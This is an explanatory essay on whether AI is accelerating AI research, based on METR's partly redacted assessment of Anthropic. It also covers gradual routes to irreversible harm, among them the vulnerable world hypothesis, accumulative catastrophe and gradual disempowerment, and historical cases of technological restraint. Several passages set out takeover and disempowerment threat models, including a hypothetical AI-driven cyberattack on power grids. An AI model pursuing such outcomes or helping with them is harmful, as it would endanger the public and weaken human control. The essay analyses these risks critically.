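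There are other reasons to discount such surveys. The technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median speedup of 3 times, well above the 1.4 to 2 times they reported for value. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Counting code avoids self-report but also requires assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that researchers' output must have more than doubled, if each line is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

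Outsiders can't check most of this, and they can examine very little of the evidence for the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, and it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which is a plausible reason for secrecy.

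### Anthropic's own estimates

In September Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, the last of which finished training in September or October. The newest results are at the end of the trend line, where they affect its slope most.

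METR's result therefore updates Anthropic's finding more than it contradicts it. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes paces well below and well above double. A year of data with its fastest stretch at the end also can't show that the faster pace will be "sustained".

However, Anthropic may have been too cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

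Adding unreleased models is reasonable only if the analyst dates all the models the same way. Suppose the analyst dates older models by their release and newer ones by the end of their training, two months before release. Twelve months of progress would then appear to take ten, and the pace would seem to rise 1.2-fold with no change in the research.

### Naam's objections

Ramez Naam published his case against an intelligence explosion on September 27, more than five weeks before METR's report. He expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology, but sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the public data. That was a fair reading of the ECI, and Mowshowitz largely concedes it. He writes that, with public models alone, one can argue for a single step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. The disagreement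 on this point therefore depends on a few models that only Anthropic and METR have been able to examine.

Naam also argues from diminishing returns. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and it may take better AI as well. If so, AI could be contributing a great deal to research without speeding up progress. At first, METR's team also thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder and depends on growing compute. They changed their minds after seeing the internal data, which is some evidence against Naam. They also found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they got more information, and they are not confident in it.

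Naam's objection about the kind of work AI can do has held up better. AI does best on short tasks with a clear answer, and he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, and METR gives this as another reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. But METR adds that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, so the estimate could also be too low.

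Even a confirmed doubling would not refute Naam's main claim, that the self-improvement loop is far too weak to sustain itself. A loop below the threshold still multiplies what goes into it, as Fermi's pile did. If each improvement in AI led to half as much improvement in the next round, the total would level off at double what people had put in. For the same reason, a doubling is compatible with the estimate that each ECI point brings a 9% gain when the loop needs 15% to sustain itself. Naam concedes that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

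### Forecasts after the report

According to Mowshowitz, METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He made only minor changes to his own forecast because he had expected something like it. He estimates that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

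The most dramatic figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She also thinks Anthropic has crossed the acceleration threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Todd extended a different series, Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the trend has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

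These are extrapolations, and each depends on a condition that METR's data do not establish. They are also not independent, since both use data from a single company, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling and two *AI 2027* authors for comments. The report is a good reason to give more weight to early dates, but the fact that several people moved their forecasts earlier after reading it adds little further evidence.

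### What to watch over the next year

Measurements can test Cotra's condition that the acceleration compounds. Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. It might hold that pace, or its pace might keep rising smoothly, doubling with every two further years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate.

| Months from now | Progress at a constant pace | Progress at a compounding pace |
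|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 years' worth | 0.5 years' worth |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The second formula reaches infinity after about 17 months, but a minimum length for a research cycle would prevent this. The difference at six months is too small to detect, because METR's interval was still 1.5 to 2.8 after a full year of data. It should be detectable at 12 months.

Epoch's public index offers a simpler check. The frontier score was 167 in September 2026. A year later it would be about 182 at 15 points a year, or about 197 at double that rate. If the break is real and Anthropic keeps releasing models, its internal lead should soon make public scores rise faster. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers should also rise, unless the change is limited to Anthropic.

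Analysts can also name October 2025 as the date of the break now, before they see any new data. They could then apply the easier test in the middle row of the first table to readings from 2027, and nobody could object that they had searched for the date.

Some tests would help identify the cause. If the pace falls back once reinforcement learning's share of computing power stops growing, the rise was probably temporary. If the faster pace holds while staff and computing power grow at a steady rate, the case that AI is causing it becomes much stronger. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes a related check of whether simple scaling trends still predict how well new models perform. A new regime would be likely if those predictions abruptly failed across many fields, but not if the trend were faster and still predictable.

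A slowdown would be harder to interpret. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. If companies do so, their models' scores will flatten whether or not the underlying loop has weakened. Anyone reading the 2027 figures will need to know how much computing power and staff time the companies chose not to use.

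## Could society pass a point of no return without a sudden leap in AI?

AI could improve steadily and still leave people unable to undo its effects. The threshold would then lie in society: how many people can cause a disaster, how well institutions recover from shocks, or how much those institutions still need people. METR's measurements of research speed wouldn't detect these changes.

Passing a point of no return needn't be dramatic. Someone who can row at 5 km an hour might drift down a river towards a weir, with the current getting slightly faster every hundred metres. Once the current exceeds 5 km an hour, the rower can't get back, but the boat doesn't lurch and the banks look the same as they did a minute earlier.

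### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn, and asked what would happen if one of them destroyed, by default, any civilisation that drew it. He hypothesised that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade.

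The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes. Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, so a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this group the apocalyptic residual.

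He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for small groups | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to destroy | Whichever country launches its nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people profit from slightly harmful actions | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 |
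| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that everyone misses | A physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |

The danger from small groups is the clearest example of how gradual progress could cross a threshold. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or at least 8,000 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the skill to build a terrible weapon, and skill and motive are unrelated, then on average fewer than one of those 8,000 will have it. If AI gradually brings the skill within reach of one person in 100, about 80 will. The expected number of capable attackers can therefore pass 1 without any single model being a leap.

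Reducing the number of people with such motives would help surprisingly little. Suppose a million people would use a weapon of this kind, and the number needed to cause devastation is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one and a million. Halving the number of willing people would prevent devastation only if more than 500,000 were needed, which has a probability of about 5%. For the same reason, Bostrom gives 5% or 10% as a plausible reduction in the risk.

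Hidden dangers are harder to quantify, but experts do sometimes misjudge how dangerous a technology is. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not in the earlier calculations, which had correctly shown that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

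None of this requires a tipping point in the strict sense, because a vulnerability can open without any feedback. It can also close again if somebody invents adequate protection. But the change is hard to reverse because people can't un-invent a weapon, and devastation may leave nobody able to repair the damage.

One objection is that the hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute. It sets no date, so a thousand safe years would not disprove it. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems right, but it gives little guidance on how much people should sacrifice now. That depends on how often destructive technologies stay ahead of protective ones, which nobody can know for technologies that don't exist yet.

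The remedy may also be as dangerous as the problem, because it could itself take humanity past a point of no return. Bostrom argues that a general defence would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones around their necks while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't say whether this risk is greater than the one the system is meant to prevent.

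Bostrom argues against waiting for a particular danger to appear before building anything so intrusive. He points out that the superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, and that a biological discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. This is a good argument for preparing early, but it applies better to measures such as monitoring DNA laboratories than to universal surveillance, which people might be unable to remove.

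### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that everyday harms such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses could add up to an existential catastrophe, though people who worry about these harms and people who worry about human extinction often treat their concerns as separate. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a superintelligent AI abruptly causes extinction or permanent collapse.

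Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public debate, and constant surveillance has destroyed much of the public's trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people don't believe the officials who are trying to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without the earlier damage might have survived the same attack.

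This resembles tipping caused by noise, in which a system close to a fold needs only a small shock to collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, accumulated harms push society close to the fold, and the cyberattack is the shock. Society declines steadily until the attack, and what follows counts as tipping only if society settles into a ruined state that sustains itself. She leaves the threshold values and dynamic models to later work, so she hasn't yet shown that such a state exists.

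Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, which is some reason to doubt that society could pass a point of no return without a sudden leap in AI. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but much weaker evidence that their effects are permanent, since trade and travel recovered.

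If society is losing resilience in the way Kasirzadeh describes, power grids, markets and public trust should take measurably longer to recover from disruptions of a similar size, just as a lake recovers more slowly near a fold. She recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find. A regulator that examined only the most powerful AI models would miss this kind of risk.

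### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could permanently lose control without a final shock or an AI that seizes power. They argue that economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so even a ruler who cares nothing for the population needs it to be fit enough to work.

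In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could break this connection:

1. AI does more and more work better or more cheaply than people. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't.
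2. Wages become a smaller share of the economy. People have less spending power relative to everyone else, and a strike does less damage.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from workers, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of further automation.
5. If people then want to reverse the process, their means of doing so have already weakened.

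The AI systems in this scenario may do exactly what their owners ask and still replace workers, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on state benefits, but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

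A falling wage share is a steady decline that a government could offset through taxes and benefits. The decline would accelerate on its own only if each loss of economic influence led, through politics, to a larger one. Companies' influence over policy could create this feedback loop, but its strength would have to be measured.

A decline in training is a more plausible source of a true tipping point. Kulveit and colleagues note that people and firms may stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If students avoid accountancy for this reason, firms run short of accountants and buy AI sooner, which deters more students. Such a profession could have two stable states, one with plenty of trainees and one with almost none.

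Even without a tipping point, the process could become irreversible, like the rower's journey. But people who do little paid work are not necessarily powerless. Governments listen closely to pensioners, who vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' rights belong to a system that still depends on human workers, and that nobody has seen how well those rights would survive in a system that doesn't. This makes it hard to judge their argument from past experience. The wage share in the figures they cite is stable, with no sign of the decline yet.

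### A model of disappearing skill

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, provides equations for one part of this problem. The model concerns people's ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems and change how they work. People maintain this ability by exploring, which means trying things out, making mistakes and revising. If AI supplies the answer immediately, they explore less:

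s = s₀ − αa

dz/dt = ηs·z^γ·(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here z is adaptive ability (from 0 to 1), s is exploration and a is reliance on AI. Without AI, exploration is s₀, and α determines how much of it AI displaces. In the second equation, the first term is ability gained through practice and the last is ability lost through disuse. The constants η and ρ set the speeds of gain and loss. The exponent γ determines how much existing ability helps people build more.

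In Battu's example s₀ is 0.85, α is 0.6, η is 4, ρ is 1 and γ is 2. Setting dz/dt to zero and ignoring the state where z is already zero gives

z(1 − z) = (1 − s)/(4s)

The left-hand side is at most 0.25, so a solution exists only if s is at least 0.5. Exploration falls to 0.5 when a reaches 0.35/0.6, or about 0.583. Beyond that level of reliance, the stable high-ability state no longer exists.

| Reliance on AI, a | Exploration, s | Border below which ability collapses | Stable high ability |
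|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | none | none |

This is a fold with hysteresis. If ability falls below 0.05, giving up AI altogether doesn't restore that ability, because too little remains to build on. Recovery then needs something extra, such as apprenticeships or retraining.

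How fast ability collapses depends heavily on how far past the threshold people go. One unit of time here is how long completely unused ability takes to fall by 63%. Starting from 0.95, ability takes about 5 units to fall below 0.05 at full reliance on AI, but about 32 units at a reliance of 0.6. People who had only just crossed the threshold could therefore have a long time to turn back.

People might not notice that they needed to change their routines. In Battu's model, people with little adaptive ability can still perform familiar tasks well, and the loss shows only when circumstances change. The chance of escaping an outdated routine varies roughly with exp(−c/z), where z is adaptive ability and c is the difficulty of the switch. If c is 1, a fall in z from 0.95 to 0.2 makes escape about fifty times less likely. Individual users also get the immediate benefits of AI but bear only part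 of the harm from a less adaptable society, so they may rely on it more than is good for everyone.

The fold depends on the assumption that γ is greater than 1. If γ is 1 and nothing else changes, ability settles at 0.74 when reliance is 0.6 and at 0.25 when reliance is complete. That would be a serious loss, but a gradual one that reverses when people stop using AI. The direction of the effect depends on the sign of α. An AI that asks for the user's own diagnosis first, or suggests several explanations to compare, could encourage exploration. That would make α negative, so more use of AI would raise ability.

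Battu cites studies in which people performed better with assistance while their memory, effort or independent skills weakened. These studies support a positive α in some settings, but they don't show that γ exceeds 1. The numbers in the example are illustrative, so 0.583 is not an estimate of a safe level of AI use. To test for hysteresis, Battu suggests giving groups the same final level of assistance after different histories of use, then seeing whether those histories affect how they handle new problems.

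*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports a similar collapse in another simulation. Human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, but falls to 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.90 and to 0.045 at 0.95. The threshold, about 0.85, is where human capability falls most steeply. A steep fall can be reversible, so it doesn't establish a second stable state. The result also doesn't confirm Battu's threshold, which is a level of reliance on AI rather than a level of AI capability.

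### Reacting before the threshold arrives

People may resist long before they become powerless. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including feedback that worsens the danger but neglecting feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines two decades later. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Resistance of this kind could hold a loop's reproduction number below 1.

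Jedlička also proposes that the *expectation* of a technological threshold could cause an abrupt social change, which he calls a social singularity. Similarly, in a bank run, a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money. If people became convinced that superintelligence was a year away, mass strikes or emergency bans could follow, even if the forecast was wrong and the technology had barely changed. The prediction might then prevent the event it described, or governments might respond to it by building the technology faster.

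This is plausible, since people often wait to see what others do before they join a protest or a panic, and crowds with similar opinions can behave very differently. But Jedlička offers a concept without a model or data. He defines a social singularity partly by whether anticipation of AI redirects its development, but ordinary legislation could do that gradually over ten years. For example, Dario Amodei's call for slower progress in September 2026 was a response to AI that hadn't arrived yet, but one executive's appeal is not an abrupt change in society.

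Jedlička's emphasis on conflict is a useful correction to the idea that a society would give up control quietly, but resistance could still fail. The early machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths, which would make a worldwide loss of control less uniform than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

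### Would slow adoption leave enough time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have much longer to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* separates a technology's invention from the development of useful products (innovation) and their spread through society (diffusion). Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool widely. Narayanan stresses that there is a large gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. If each stage takes years, institutions can deal with problems as they arise.

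Recent data on use give this view mixed support. By Todd's figures, revenue at frontier AI companies grew about fifteenfold over 2024 and 2025 combined, so customers were clearly not waiting decades to buy the technology. But revenue doesn't show whether they had reorganised their work around it, and a small number of heavy users can account for much of the growth. In METR's survey, technical workers reported a larger gain in speed than in the value of their work, which supports Narayanan's distinction between a capable tool and a useful result.

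Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies. Anthropic's staff used its most capable model before the public could. Many of the barriers that delay adoption in a hospital or a court hardly exist at these companies. Slow adoption in the wider economy therefore provides little protection against a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

Slow adoption also provides little protection against the small groups Bostrom describes. A terrorist cell could learn to use AI in a month even if a hundred million offices took twenty years to adopt it properly. The average rate of adoption matters more for jobs, schools and government, where harm depends on what large numbers of people do.

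*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that a slow change can still differ in kind from earlier ones. The calculator took over arithmetic and left people to decide what to calculate, but AI may eventually do both. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen gradually. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether institutions would use the extra years to protect people, because they expect the incentive to do so to weaken as AI spreads. If so, measures such as guaranteed incomes or protected training would be easiest to win early, while employers and governments still depended on the people asking for them.

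## Can a technology be slowed or stopped?

Guaranteed incomes and protected training would help people live with advanced AI. Slowing the technology is a more direct response. A common objection, which has a strong and a weak version, is that nobody can slow it.

Technological determinism is the strong version of the view that technology can't be slowed or stopped. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, van de Poel says it assumes that technology follows its own laws, which people can hardly influence, and that it has fixed effects on society. Both pessimists and optimists have believed this. The French thinker Jacques Ellul feared that efficiency would crowd out other values, while American advertisers in the early 1900s told the public that new inventions brought social progress.

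The weak version of the argument that a technology can't be stopped allows for human choice. Its premise is that somebody will build anything that is possible and profitable, so one person's refusal only changes who builds it first.

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide, if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease. The conjecture sets no date, and it does not predict that people will do everything they become able to do. Edward Teller, for example, planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

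### Simultaneous invention

The best evidence for the weak version is how often several people invent the same thing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently, and concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". As *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, he pointed out that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after Cavendish died, and that other scientists made them again.

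More recent writers agree. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more teams had invented almost all of them independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) compares this to biological evolution and suggests that if history were rerun, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

However, a list of coincidences doesn't show how common they are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that could. In a 1966 survey of academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten was about 2.5% per project. A later study of structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein they map, found 2.9%. If the chance stays at 2–3% a year, an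 abandoned idea has a 54–67% chance of remaining unpublished for 20 years.

More people work on ideas that look important in advance. For example, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that nobody discovers it in 20 years is 12%. Many people already consider advanced AI extremely important, so the loss of any one laboratory would probably delay it very little.

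Restraint rarely works by removing one inventor. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* many investigators are focusing on the problem. Laws, funding decisions and taboos can reduce that focus. Gray's patent application shows that the world didn't need Bell to get the telephone, but not that the telephone would have arrived on time if most countries had banned research on it.

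Valuable ideas can also go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses this example to argue that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

### The case against inevitability

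The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in the 1970s that technology seems to run by itself only because people misunderstand it. As van de Poel explains, Winner thought many designs embody political choices. One of his examples was the huge concrete plazas that American universities built to defuse student demonstrations, when they could have chosen another design. But he thought the atomic bomb, by its nature, needed an authoritarian structure to control it.

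Winner later criticised scholars who had taken up similar ideas. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes his complaint that their methods helped them reconstruct past choices but were "distinctly impotent" for present ones. His warning is fair, because historians may show that people could have designed a technology differently but not how anyone could change its course today.

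In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp similarly criticise researchers who study existential risk for often treating dangerous technologies as if they simply arrive, and rarely examining what drives people to create them. They also discuss a more sophisticated view, in which military and economic competition selects for technologies that give someone an advantage. Even on that view, they argue, nobody has properly explained why bans would be less feasible than speeding up safer technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Their objection is a good one, because that alternative also requires the ability to slow down a technology.

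Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. Such examples refute the strong version, but the weak version could still be true of technologies with the right mix of profit and competition.

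### Four cases of restraint

| Case | Who held back | How long | Main cost | What ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Molecular biologists | About seven months, 1974–75 | Delayed research | Safety guidelines replaced the moratorium |
| Nuclear power | Some governments and utilities | Decades | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Public opposition, regulation and high building costs |
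| Heritable human genome editing | Scientists and clinics in most countries | Since the method became practical, with a known violation in 2018 | Possible medical benefits | Laws, professional norms and doubts about safety |
| Mirror life | Scientists who might have built it | Since December 2024 | Mostly future research | Scientists' warnings, and nobody can build it yet |

In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. These included experiments that would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. The biotechnology industry hardly existed yet, so few people stood to lose money, and researchers could reasonably expect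 the pause to be short.

Nuclear power is much better evidence that people can restrain a technology when doing so means giving up something valuable. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety oversight made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. At first, each doubling of world nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From around 1970, opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Nuclear power then struggled to compete, which reduced construction further. This required no worldwide agreement. Italy banned nuclear power, while France built many plants.

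AI Impacts thinks the current safety rules for nuclear power are a grave mistake, so nuclear power shows that restraint can last, not that it was wise. The example also concerns the use of a technology that engineers already knew how to build, whereas many people who worry about AI want to stop companies from creating certain systems at all.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Grace observes that countries have barely pursued this technology, even without explicit coordination and even though it might make them more competitive. But the temptation has been limited so far, because the procedure is risky and parents can often avoid inherited diseases by screening embryos.

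Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They recommended against creating such bacteria without strong evidence that it would be safe. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror cells. The warning came unusually early, since they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. The restraint remains almost untested because nobody has yet had to give up a working technology.

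A technology is easier to slow or stop early, before people have built careers and companies around it. But at that stage people don't know enough about its effects, and by the time they know more, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel describes this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who formulated it in 1980.

### The technologies nobody remembers

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. The project has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

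AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using such trials for COVID-19 vaccines cost $1–10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths. Regulators are cautious partly because they get blamed when something they approve goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well.

These totals overstate the temptation, because no single actor could have captured most of the value. A drug company would not have earned trillions of dollars by ending the pandemic a month or two earlier. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

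Geoengineering also shows how quickly restraint can weaken. Scientists treated research on cooling the planet as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Environmental groups and many scientists still oppose experiments, so large-scale use hasn't followed.

The historical record may make restraint look rarer than it is, because people tend to forget technologies that nobody built. Suppose governments considered 100 weapons, built 20 and abandoned 80, and historians recorded all 20 of the built weapons but only 10 of the abandoned ones. Someone reading the histories would conclude that governments build two thirds of the weapons they consider, when the true share is a fifth.

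The legal scholar Matthijs Maas discusses this bias in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). His examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a proposed Soviet computer network. His wider survey lists about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

Searching for cases of restraint also creates a bias in the opposite direction, because it can count technologies that failed for ordinary reasons. Maas suggests that electric cars declined in the early 1900s partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the limited range of batteries is at least as plausible an explanation. He accepts that cost and technical doubts explain some of his cases. The existing collections show that restraint is possible, but they can't show how often it succeeds. To measure that, researchers would need to list attempts at restraint before knowing how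 they turned out.

### How AI compares

Restraint was easiest in these cases when few people could build the technology, others could see them doing it, and nobody was giving up much profit. It also helped if a few violations were tolerable.

Only a small group of companies can train the most advanced AI models, so one or more governments could in principle negotiate with all of them. However, these companies compete fiercely and are not all in the same country.

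The largest training runs need huge data centres, which are difficult to hide because of their power supply and cooling. But AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

This advantage may also be temporary. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a training run that now needs a 1,000-megawatt site would need about 37 megawatts in three years and 4 megawatts in five. A rule based on the size of a data centre would have to cover smaller and smaller sites to keep restraining today's frontier capabilities.

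Expected profit is the condition least favourable to slowing AI. Judging by their rapidly growing revenue, frontier AI companies capture far more of the technology's value than anybody could have captured from geoengineering. According to Verfassungsblog, restraint was more likely when a project was long, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they develop the next.

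Restraint is possible even when a technology has military value. According to Maas, countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. But the United States and Russia, the leading nuclear powers, kept their weapons, and a limit on frontier AI would have to bind the leading countries and companies.

Open models are harder to restrain because people can keep copies of the published parameters, which the developer can't reliably recall. If open models were a year behind the frontier, a pause that covered only closed models would give open developers about a year to catch up. A wider agreement could still prevent more capable models, but it couldn't remove the ones already in circulation.

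How many failures a restraint can tolerate may matter most. He Jiankui's experiment did not make heritable genome editing common, and one extra nuclear plant adds only a limited amount of risk. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world. If so, one violation could be catastrophic even if a restraint on AI were as successful as the one on genome editing.

### If one side stops

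According to the rivalry argument, restraint is pointless because someone else will continue. Grace tests this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one player builds, that player also takes 10 units from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, in which each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

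Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table shows a player's average result for several levels of risk. The 20% row is calculated from her rules, but she doesn't discuss that case.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
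| 20% | 5 | −10 | −3 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −10 | −6 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 |

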